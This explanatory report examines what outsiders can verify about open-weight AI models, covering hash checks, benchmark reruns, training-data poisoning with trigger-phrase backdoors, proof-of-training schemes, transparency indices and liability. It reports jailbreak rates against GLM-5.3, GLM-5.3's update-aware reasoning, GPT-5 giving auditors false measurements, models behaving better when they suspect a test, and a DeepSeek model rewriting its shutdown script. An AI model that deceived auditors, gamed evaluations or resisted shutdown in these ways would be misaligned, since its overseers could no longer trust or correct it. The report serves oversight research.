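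Blame can also become divided before anyone trains a model. A company can put a dataset in the public domain, benefit from what others build with it, and later disown any model that learned something harmful from it. If somebody has planted false medical studies in the data, a wrong answer might be the fault of that person, of whoever compiled the dataset, or of the developer who failed to check it. Publishing the data helps investigators find the false studies, but it does not settle which of the three should be held responsible.

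Nobel and colleagues call tuning a model to a known audit "performative transparency", and compare it with financial firms that comply with the rules on paper while avoiding real oversight. An auditor can guard against it by keeping some questions secret, so holding a developer to account may require the auditor to be less open than the developer. Some records may also need to stay secret. If a bank published the live decisions of its fraud-detection system, criminals could study them to avoid being caught.

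Nobel and colleagues conclude that regulators should decide separately for each component what a developer must disclose and to whom. A regulator or an independent auditor might see logs that the public may not. Nobel and colleagues also want compulsory disclosure, audits that regulators can enforce and legal penalties for developers that do not comply. Closed developers, too, can choose flattering results and train for known tests, often with less risk that an outsider will find out. These problems arise from partial disclosure, which is also all that most open-weight releases provide.

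## What outsiders can verify when a model is open

People who use a published model rely on some or all of four claims: the file they have is the one the developer released, the model scores as reported on a given test, it was trained on the stated data, and it has no hidden behaviour. Anyone can check the first claim in minutes, but there is not yet a way to rule out hidden behaviour, even with the weights, the training data and the training code.

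| Claim | With a closed model | What the weights add | What the data adds | What the code adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is the released file | Comparing answers over time | An exact check by hash | Nothing | Nothing |
| It scores as reported | A rerun through the API | A rerun on a copy that cannot change | A search for leaked test questions | The exact test settings |
| It learned from the stated data | The developer's word | Weak clues | Something to search | A recipe to repeat approximately |
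| It has no hidden behaviour | Sampling answers | Unlimited sampling and a look inside | A search for planted documents | A check on how the developer chose and ordered the data |

Zingg and colleagues, security researchers at ETH Zurich, reviewed the existing research on these checks. They conclude that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree, much more than users of open-source software do. They also doubt that openness keeps developers honest when outsiders have little chance of catching a lie. The supporters' verification argument depends on that chance. Openness does make deception harder, because a dishonest developer has to fool people who can inspect the weights, data and code as well as people who see only the answers.

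### The released file

A hospital that downloads Moonshot's Kimi model from another website can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one from Moonshot. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash. The hospital has to get the reference hash from Moonshot itself, because someone who alters the model can post a matching hash beside it. A match shows only that the copy is faithful, so it wouldn't reveal anything harmful that Moonshot had built into the original.

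The check is harder when the hospital rents the model from a host and never sees the file. The host could save money by running a compressed version or a smaller model. If the weights are published, the customer can compare the host's answers with those of the original model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) did this for commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models. Since a chatbot's answers vary, the study collected several answers to each prompt from both the host and its own copy of the model, then calculated how often identical models would differ that much by chance. The answers from 11 of the 31 hosted versions did not match those from Meta's weights. Compression or a software fault can also change a model's answers, so a mismatch doesn't show that a host was dishonest.

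A later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found that tests which compare only text can miss subtle changes such as compression. A host can also substitute a cheaper model for only some requests, or recognise the test questions and answer those with the real model. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word works better, but many hosts do not reveal them.

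Customers of a closed model have no copy of it to use as a reference. They can save its answers on launch day and compare them with later ones, which may reveal that something has changed, but they can't tell whether the launch-day model was the one the developer had tested.

### The reported score

With the weights, outsiders can rerun a test on the same model they intend to use. If the training code includes the developer's test code, they can also see the exact wording of the questions and the settings. Without these details, two honest testers can get different scores. With the training data, outsiders can check for cheating. If the test questions are in the data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. Zingg and colleagues point out that users of a closed model cannot make this check.

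When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, outsiders could use the published weights to discover that an advertised score was misleading. Meta's announcement cited a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place, but Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, as the announcement acknowledged in small print. People who tried the released version noticed that it wrote quite differently. LMArena then added the released version to the ranking, where it came 32nd.

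Users of a closed model could also have noticed that its answers differed from those on LMArena, but the developer could have blamed a later update. Meta could not use that explanation because thousands of people had already downloaded the model file.

Outsiders can test safety in the same way. After Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to try to bypass the model's safeguards in simulated attacks, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment of the model's hacking abilities twelve days earlier. Neither group needed Z.AI's permission, because the weights were public.

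Fasano and colleagues published their results through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, and report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the GLM-5.3 tests on the same weights, but repeating the tests of Anthropic's models requires access that Anthropic controls.

Even a perfect rerun can miss a rare failure. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. Each test conversation then has a 0.999 chance of going well. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of *n* conversations go well is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.999ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs this to fall to 5%:

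0.999ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

The tester therefore needs about 3,000 conversations. For any small failure rate, the number of tests needed is about 3 divided by the rate, so a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 tests. A tester who has the weights can run as many tests as the hardware allows.

Even if a model passes 3,000 tests, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be close to 1 in 1,000. A chatbot with a million conversations a year would then give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a year. The test conversations also have to resemble the real ones. If the testers write in careful English and the patients write in slang or Spanish, the tests may be a poor measure of the risk to patients.

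### The stated training data

Outsiders can search published training data, but showing that the model learned from this data and nothing else is much harder. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that a model's weights do not link back to the data that shaped them. Researchers can try to work out whether a particular document was in the training set, for instance by checking whether the model predicts the document's text unusually well. Zingg and colleagues report that such tests are generally weak on large general-purpose models, and that having the weights improves them only slightly.

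Open-source software has a better solution. Anyone can rebuild the program from its published code under controlled conditions and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the developer distributes. If they match, the program came from that code. Users still have to trust the tools that built the program, the outside components it relies on and the people who reviewed it. But a developer who hid something in the program and left it out of the published code would run a serious risk of being caught.

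The equivalent for a model would be to train it again from the published data and code. Very few organisations could afford to do this for a leading model, and even they would almost certainly get different weights.

The weights differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but training involves a huge number of sums. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a graphics chip may split each sum among thousands of parallel units, and that different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each training step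 starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences carry forward.

An honest developer's model would therefore fail the comparison too, so a dishonest developer could publish a clean dataset, train on a slightly different one, and blame any mismatch on rounding. Zingg and colleagues warn that a government auditor might carefully inspect data and code that the developer never used for the released model, and then officially approve that model.

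A developer that lies crudely about its training data still risks being caught. If its model can recite a novel that is missing from the published data, the developer needs to explain how the model learned it. Outsiders can also retrain part of a model and check whether the result is roughly as expected. These checks could expose a large undisclosed source, but probably not a few hundred extra documents.

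The published data can also be less complete than it looks. Some developers publish a list of web addresses, and those pages may later change or disappear. Many datasets also include text that other AI models wrote. According to Zingg and colleagues, such text makes up much of the data that Nvidia used to teach Nemotron 3 mathematics and coding. A model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training examples. Anyone can read those examples, but if a closed or open-weight model wrote them, outsiders cannot tell what that model learned from.

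### Hidden behaviour

Some hidden behaviour arises without anyone intending it. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported an example in Z.AI's GLM-5.3 (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). Its researchers were reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests when they noticed that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. In some transcripts it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely later, and it took this into account in its decision. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to provoke such reasoning.

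They call this update-aware reasoning, and they worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training and so keep those goals. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. The finding shows that outsiders can notice something in an open model that they weren't looking for, and other researchers can now look for it in the same weights. It does not show that the model is dangerous.

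Apollo Research has also tested closed models with their developers' cooperation. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that the model would sometimes submit false measurements to auditors to avoid regulatory violations. The evaluations were for the safety document OpenAI published with the model. An outsider without such an arrangement can test a closed model only after release, and often cannot read its full reasoning.

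A closed developer has turned out to be better placed to observe update-aware reasoning. In December 2026 OpenAI reported the same kind of reasoning in an internal model. It appeared in about 40 of 500,000 sampled training episodes, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI finds 'update-aware reasoning' in about 40 of 500,000 sampled RL rollouts* (2026). That is 1 in 12,500, so by the earlier formula a tester would need about 37,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

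OpenAI could search its own training records for such episodes. An open-weight release usually contains only the finished model. Højmark and Newman argue that this is not enough, because update-aware reasoning is most worrying during training, and they want evaluators to study models throughout that process. Z.AI could therefore check GLM-5.3's training for much more than Apollo could find in the released weights. But outsiders know about OpenAI's internal model only because the company chose to tell them.

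Models can also reason about whether they are being tested. In its earlier work on training, OpenAI found reasoning so elaborate that its researchers struggled to tell whether it treated the situation as a safety test. If a model behaves better when its reasoning suggests it may be in a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. This problem affects both open and closed models, and running more tests of the same kind does not help.

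Planted behaviour can be even harder to find. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Suppose someone trained the pharmacy's model to recommend ten times the safe dose whenever a message contains a certain sequence of five words. Even if the phrase works every time, the tester could run 3,000 or 3 million ordinary conversations and see nothing wrong, because practically nobody types the phrase by accident.

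Guessing the phrase is not practical either. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences, and trying them all at a million per second would take about ten billion years.

Planting a backdoor may take surprisingly little material. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

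The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but this did not protect it. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make large models very hard to poison.

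The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. On Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The attack also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The poisoned Llama model still behaved normally on requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard tests, so rerunning those tests to check its published scores would not have revealed the attack.

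These results do not show that anyone has poisoned a leading model in this way. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. One more useful to an attacker, such as making a coding assistant steal passwords when it sees a certain file name, might need more documents. Further training on clean text weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies of this were inconclusive. Still, an attacker might need only a few hundred web pages, which almost anyone could publish.

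When a developer publishes its training data, investigators can search it for poisoned documents, but 250 are easy to miss. If documents in the largest model's training set averaged 1,000 words or pieces of words, the set would contain about 260 million documents, roughly a million for every poisoned one. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned document. Software could probably pick out gibberish, but documents that teach a subtler behaviour may look ordinary. Zingg and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can hide a capability in encrypted form until the trigger appears.

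With the weights, researchers can look for a backdoor in the model's internal calculations as well as in its answers. Zingg and colleagues report that both approaches catch some poisoned models but often miss those whose bad behaviour needs no trigger. Theorists have also proved that some backdoors can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the model. Someone can also poison a model by manipulating the selection or order of harmless documents, and reviewers with the training code can look for this in the part that loads the data. But publishing the data filters also shows attackers what they have to get past.

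Even a successful search may not show who planted the poisoned documents, because the developer can say, perhaps truthfully, that its software collected them from the web with the rest of the training data.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

A proof of training has to be very exact to rule out poisoning. Suppose a method could show that a developer had used 99.99% of the stated data. For the 13-billion-weight model, the remaining 0.01% would be about 26 million words or pieces of words, roughly 60 times the amount of poisoned text in the experiment. Researchers have proposed several ways to prove how a developer trained a model, but none yet works for the largest models.

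In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. A checker repeats the training for some of these intervals and sees whether each result is close to the next saved copy. The checker can't require an exact match because of the rounding problem, and this makes forgery possible. Zingg and colleagues judge the method too fragile to give sufficient guarantees, and Donaghy and colleagues add that it could miss a backdoor planted with only a few examples.

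A zero-knowledge proof of training uses cryptography instead. The developer produces a mathematical certificate that a given training procedure, applied to a given dataset, produced a given set of weights. Others can check the certificate without repeating the training or seeing the data. This would suit developers who cannot publish copyrighted or private material, and in principle a closed developer could use it too. But producing the certificate takes far more computation than the training itself, too much to be practical according to Zingg and colleagues.

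With attested training, outsiders trust the hardware instead of the developer. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to tamper with. The processor measures the code it has loaded, and the training code adds hashes of the data it used and the weights it produced. The processor signs the resulting report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. Anyone can compare the report with the published code, data and weights, and the comparison fails if the developer altered any of them.

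The user has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area. So far, researchers have shown that attested training works for small models and for fine-tuning. The full comparison requires the data, code and weights, so the public can make it only for a fully open model. The developer of a closed model could show all three to a regulator under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to rely on the regulator's findings.

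Another approach is to remove the rounding problem so that outsiders can repeat the training exactly, and the company Gensyn has taken this furthest. In September 2026 it released Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights. Its software makes different kinds of chips add numbers in the same order, round them in the same way and draw the same random numbers. It also gives every document a fixed place in the training sequence, however many machines take part. Gensyn published the training data, a copy of the weights after every 100 steps, and a hash for each step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and detect even one wrong bit by comparing the result with the published record.

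Gensyn trained the model on 48 graphics chips for about four weeks, so one such chip would need years to repeat the run. Donaghy and colleagues, who work for the company, therefore want many auditors to check different steps. If Gensyn had secretly added documents in 250 of the roughly 85,000 steps, auditors who replayed about 1,000 steps chosen at random would have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them. If it had added documents in only one step, they would need to replay about 95% of the run for the same chance.

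Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training with their method takes about five times as long as ordinary, well-optimised training. Partly for this reason, they used about a tenth as much text as Ai2 had used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scores worse on standard tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,700 times as many weights as Open-1B. The audit covers only the main stage of training. A chatbot normally goes through several more stages before release, and any of them could introduce a backdoor. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's calculation software, which the company describes as proprietary.

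Both sides would have much less to argue about if outsiders could confirm, at reasonable cost, that a frontier model's weights came from the published data and code through every stage of training. Attested training may make this possible sooner, since Nvidia has begun to build protected areas into its graphics chips, and Zingg and colleagues think this could soon remove the limit on size. Exact replay requires less trust in chip makers but would have to become much cheaper. Neither method would show that the data was harmless. But if a backdoor turned up in a model verified this way, its cause would have to be in the published data or code, where investigators could look for it.

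## Whether open developers disclose more, and what disclosure costs them

A developer can publish a model's weights but keep private the data, code and test results that many checks on the model require. Developers of open-weight models disclose more on average than developers of closed ones, but a few unusually forthcoming companies account for most of the difference. Some supporters of openness argue that the law penalizes developers for being open, because anything they publish can become evidence against them.

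### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they tell the public about their main general-purpose model. A group of mostly university researchers has published it since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which applies 100 yes-or-no tests to each company. Examples include whether the company names its five largest sources of public data, reports risk tests when it releases the model, and has a policy to protect whistleblowers. Thirty-four of the tests concern what went into the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards. Two researchers score each test separately, settle any disagreement, and let the company respond. Companies earn points only for disclosure, so a company can earn one by publishing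 a bad result.

Open-weight developers scored higher than closed ones in all three editions, though only slightly in 2024. The last two columns are averages of the companies' individual scores.

| Edition | Companies | Overall average | Open-weight developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 51 | 31 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 59 | 57 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 50 | 35 |

The changes from year to year are hard to interpret. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies revealed new information on 16.6 tests on average. For 2025 they made many tests stricter and left only nine of the 100 unchanged. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).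 The drop from 58 to 41 therefore reflects harder tests as well as greater secrecy. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (November 2026) still relies on it.

Two of the five open-weight developers in the 2025 edition scored much higher than the other three. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. (Wan and colleagues give Meta 28 in one passage, but only 31 fits their overall average.) Writer, a closed developer, scored 72, more than every open developer except IBM.

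IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to other businesses. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it. IBM advertises its Granite models by pointing out that some other models were trained on pirated data. Without these three companies, open developers average 29.7 and closed ones 29.6. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that how much a company discloses may depend more on who its customers are than on whether it publishes its weights.

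Publishing the weights earns a developer some points almost automatically, because one test is whether the weights are public. Anyone who downloads them can also work out the model's size and design, so the developer gains little by keeping these secret. All five open developers scored at least 75% on basic information about the model, and six of the eight closed ones scored zero. But nobody can learn from the weights which websites the developer copied, what its safety tests found or how many complaints it has received. DeepSeek earned no points for monitoring its model after release.

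An open developer cannot see how people use private copies of its model. The researchers often give credit to a company that says it lacks the information and names whoever has it, so some low scores may be less unfair than they seem.

A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), covers only models with published weights. It applied 24 of the Index's tests, all about the main stage of training, to 41 releases. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for a first pass and then checked every score themselves. The 27 releases with little more than open weights met 5.19 of the 24 tests on average, and the 14 that also came with training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, met 16.07. Part of this gap results from how the releases were grouped, because access to code and data defines the second group and also counts toward the score. Still, every release in the second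 group met at least 14 tests, while none in the first met more than 10.

Developers also tend to disclose less with later releases in a model family. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the later one met fewer tests in 11 cases and more in six. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 points to 5, then 4, then 3. Meta's Llama fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8, but Meta's later reports never restored the first Llama's list of named data sources and the share of training text from each. The scores count an earlier document only if the developer explicitly says in the later release that it still applies, so some of the drops may be due to careless paperwork.

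### Safety tests published with open models

Nobody seems to have counted how many open releases of 2026 came with safety test results, but several studies provide partial evidence. In the 2025 Index, four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Two were open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, and two were closed, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

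*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page on which a developer describes its model, and 75.2% of the models had some safety information. However, the study measured this by counting words related to safety, which a card can contain without reporting any tests. Many cards only warn that the model "may generate harmful content", without reporting which tests the developer ran or when the model failed them. The more popular models were no better documented than the less popular ones, so demand from users does not seem to improve the cards.

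The most informative safety test for an open model is to try to fine-tune its safeguards away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, they knew of no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such a test before release. They worry that developers who skip it will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only in ordinary tests. Some newer developers do explain their decisions. In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which describes how it assessed its Inkling models.

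### Whether the law punishes openness

Some argue that developers are punished for being open about their training data. If two developers train on the same web pages, which include copyrighted books and people's personal details, but only one publishes its data, an author can search that data, find their novel and sue. The author can only suspect that the other developer used it. The developer that published its data is therefore more likely to be sued for doing the same thing, which gives other developers a reason to publish less.

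Zingg and colleagues write that legal uncertainty has already led to a decline in open training data. They expect a model to attract more lawsuits if a government or another prominent customer uses it. Developers who plan to publish their data may also avoid good material they would have used if they were keeping the data private, which can make their models worse.

The image dataset LAION-5B shows how much outsiders can find in published data. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022 as a list of about 5.85 billion links to images, with captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse. He chose candidates using LAION's own estimates of which images were unsafe, then compared them with digital fingerprints of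 known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008.

LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that child-protection groups had helped it identify. People who already had the old list could keep it, and the models trained on it did not change. But anyone who trained a model on the new version avoided those links.

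A developer that had privately collected the same images would probably have escaped the scandal, and the images might still be in its data. The public often knows little about how closed image generators handle this danger. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no model card, and among the model cards that did exist, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety. Developers may still have safeguards they do not describe.

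LAION's openness mainly hurt its reputation. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a picture in its dataset, but a Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 because it had copied the picture for scientific research. A company training a commercial model might not have that defence.

Published weights can also become evidence, even when the training data stays secret. In 2025, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of certain books several open-weight models had memorised. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The calculation uses the probability the model gives to each token. Many closed services do not reveal these probabilities, so outsiders could not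 have made the same measurement on them.

The figure was much lower for most of the books they tested. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, it was 0.13%. Kadrey was then one of the authors suing Meta, so the published weights provided evidence that Meta could use in its defence, as well as evidence that other authors could use against it.

Kadrey's lawsuit also shows how a list of sources can be used against the developer that publishes it. The complaint, filed in July 2023, cited Meta's paper on the first Llama, which named a collection of books among the training data. The Llama 2 paper, published eleven days after the complaint, had no such list. This lawsuit is unlikely to explain the change, given the timing, but authors and artists were already suing other developers. Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold the list, since competitors would have liked to see it.

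Keeping a model closed has not protected developers from lawsuits. Anthropic publishes neither its weights nor its training data, yet it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors in which evidence showed that it had downloaded millions of pirated books. In the New York Times's suit against OpenAI, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised. Simple prompts got the lyrics out of ChatGPT, so the claimant did not need the weights.

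Openness therefore matters most at the start of a case. A claimant needs some grounds to sue before a court will order a company to open its files, and a search of published data can provide them. This helps someone whose medical photograph has ended up in a dataset more than it helps a newspaper with a large legal budget. It can fairly be called a penalty on openness, but the same search also lets the person in the photograph discover that it is in the dataset.

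Companies can still disclose despite the penalty. IBM earned all 34 of the Index's points for what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that lawsuits and competition help explain why companies in general are secretive, but cannot explain why they differ so much.

### Why lawsuits can discourage safety testing

Copyright claims mostly affect what developers say about their data. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that injury claims can discourage developers from looking for dangers at all. He observes that a company that studies its product's risks creates evidence that the product causes harm and that the company knew. Evidence of that knowledge can expose it to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish serious wrongdoing. The same has happened with makers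 of toxic substances. Regulators in many other industries can also demand tests, and he thinks AI developers face much less pressure of that kind.

Suppose a developer suspects that its model has a flaw that would cause $50 million of harm. If it never investigates, the victims have a one in ten chance of proving their case, so it expects to pay $5 million. If it confirms the flaw and releases the model anyway, their chance rises to eight in ten and punitive damages double the award to $100 million, so it expects to pay $80 million. A developer that confirms the flaw will therefore want to fix it. Investigating makes sense if the fix costs $2 million, but if it costs $20 million, a developer that cares only about money will prefer not to know, even though the fix would prevent $50 million of harm.

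Testing can also help a developer in court. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after talking to ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and published the results. The family alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Records of testing can support either side. Ramakrishnan accepts that diligence is a defence but still thinks creating such records is risky for a company.

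Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to doubt that strict liability would remove the problem, even though a developer would have to pay whether or not it was careless. First, proof that a company knew of a danger would still make punitive damages possible and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. Lawmakers could abolish those payments, but he thinks the remaining damages might be too small to make companies careful. Second, a victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, so proof that the product caused the harm would be even more dangerous to the company, and the company would have more reason to avoid creating it.

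His example is a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If a criminal uses the published model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved than if the criminal had used an API with logs. The developer may therefore reduce its legal risk by choosing the more dangerous kind of release. Under negligence, though not under strict liability, it must also worry that a jury will find the choice itself careless.

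This argument doesn't show that negligence is better overall, because strict liability would still let some victims recover damages when they can prove what caused their injury but not that anyone was careless. Ramakrishnan himself is open to a limited form of strict liability for models that malfunction badly.

### Whether outside testing solves the problem

A developer gains less by not looking for flaws if outsiders will look anyway. Suppose outside researchers are likely to find the flaw in the earlier example, which raises the victims' chance of proving their case from one in ten to six in ten. The developer now expects to pay $30 million if it does nothing, so a $20 million fix becomes worth making. Open release could therefore weaken the incentive that Ramakrishnan describes.

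Outsiders sometimes find things that a developer might have preferred not to know. In November 2026, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with filters on, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who tested only the filtered version would have seen the lower figure. About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy requiring a separate approval before it releases a model's weights. The test did not necessarily prompt the policy, which the company may have been preparing for months.

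But outsiders usually begin testing after the weights are public, when it is too late to recall a dangerous model. A developer may also decide not to pay for tests that outsiders will do for free, especially if its own results could be used against it. Ramakrishnan's point about tracing also still applies. Outsiders may prove that a model can help with a cyberattack, but a victim must show that it helped with the attack that harmed them. If publishing the weights makes this much harder to show, victims' chance of winning could fall even though the flaw is public knowledge.

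Open release probably helps most with flaws that appear in ordinary use and harm people who know which model they were using, as in the pharmacy case. It helps least with crimes by anonymous users. It also doesn't let outsiders search a company's emails to learn whether the company knew about a danger before release.

Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could discourage developers from staying ignorant of their models' risks. A developer that had caused an injury would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for and report the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that this would be enough and ultimately wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with independent checks. The public might still not see the results. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent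 laws increasingly focus on non-public disclosure.

### How to tell whether liability is reducing openness

The drop in disclosure does not by itself show that developers fear lawsuits, because they also worry about competitors and good documentation takes time. Among the companies that declined to take part in the 2025 Index, one said it was too busy, another said it was not an AI developer, and a third said this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses. However, a company that feared lawsuits might not have said so.

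One test would be to compare disclosures that carry different legal risks. Naming a collection of pirated books is much more likely to bring a lawsuit than stating how many chips a training run used. If liability is the main reason developers disclose less, they should stop naming their data sources well before they stop reporting their computing power. Islam and Zaman's counts show little sign of this so far. Across their 24 comparisons, later releases gained six points and lost ten for disclosing computing power, and gained nine and lost 13 for disclosing how the developer processed its data. Disclosing computing power carries little copyright risk, so the decline there suggests competition or neglect. A better test would separately track how often developers name their sources, using each document as it stood on release day, and check whether the rate fell after major lawsuits and settlements.

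Researchers could also compare countries. If copyright risk discourages disclosure, developers in countries where the law clearly allows training on copyrighted works should disclose more about their training data than similar companies elsewhere. A court ruling or new law that changes the risk in one country but not another would make the comparison stronger.

The most useful figures on safety testing would be the share of completed tests that a developer publishes and the number it considered but decided not to run. Company records might also show how often a developer dropped a planned release of weights or data on its lawyers' advice. Only the companies have these records, so a regulator would have to demand the figures, or researchers would have to collect them under a promise of confidentiality.

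## Tracing a harm to a model and a person

A developer's test results may show that its model can help with a cyberattack. A hospital that loses its records to such an attack still has to find the attacker and, if it wants to sue the developer, show that the attacker used that developer's model. Investigators might arrest someone without learning which model wrote the code, or identify the model without learning who typed the request.

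### Who holds the records

A criminal who uses a closed model leaves records with its developer. Downloading an open model and running it at home leaves far fewer records, and the most useful ones stay on the criminal's own computer.

| Record | Who holds it | How long it lasts | How a victim gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account, payment and internet address | Closed developer, or the host of an open model | Often years for payments, less for the rest | Court order, or through the police |
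| Prompts, answers and times | Closed developer, or the host of an open model | Often weeks, sometimes not at all | The same, if the request arrives before deletion |
| Download of an open model | Repository | Varies, and may not name anyone | The same |
| Rental of a computer to run it | Cloud company | As long as its billing records | The same, but this seldom reveals the prompts |
| Prompts and answers on a private machine | The user | Until the user deletes them | Police seizure, once there is a suspect |
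| Traces of the attack itself | The victim | As long as the victim keeps them | Already has them |

The logs of a closed service can be deleted before anyone asks for them. OpenAI's published policy in 2025 was to keep API requests and answers for up to 30 days, and some business customers could arrange for it to keep none. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that organisations took an average of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. A court can stop the deletion, as the judge in the New York Times's suit did in May 2025 by ordering OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased. The order stayed in force until September. But a victim has to know which company holds the logs, and attack code doesn't usually show which service generated it.

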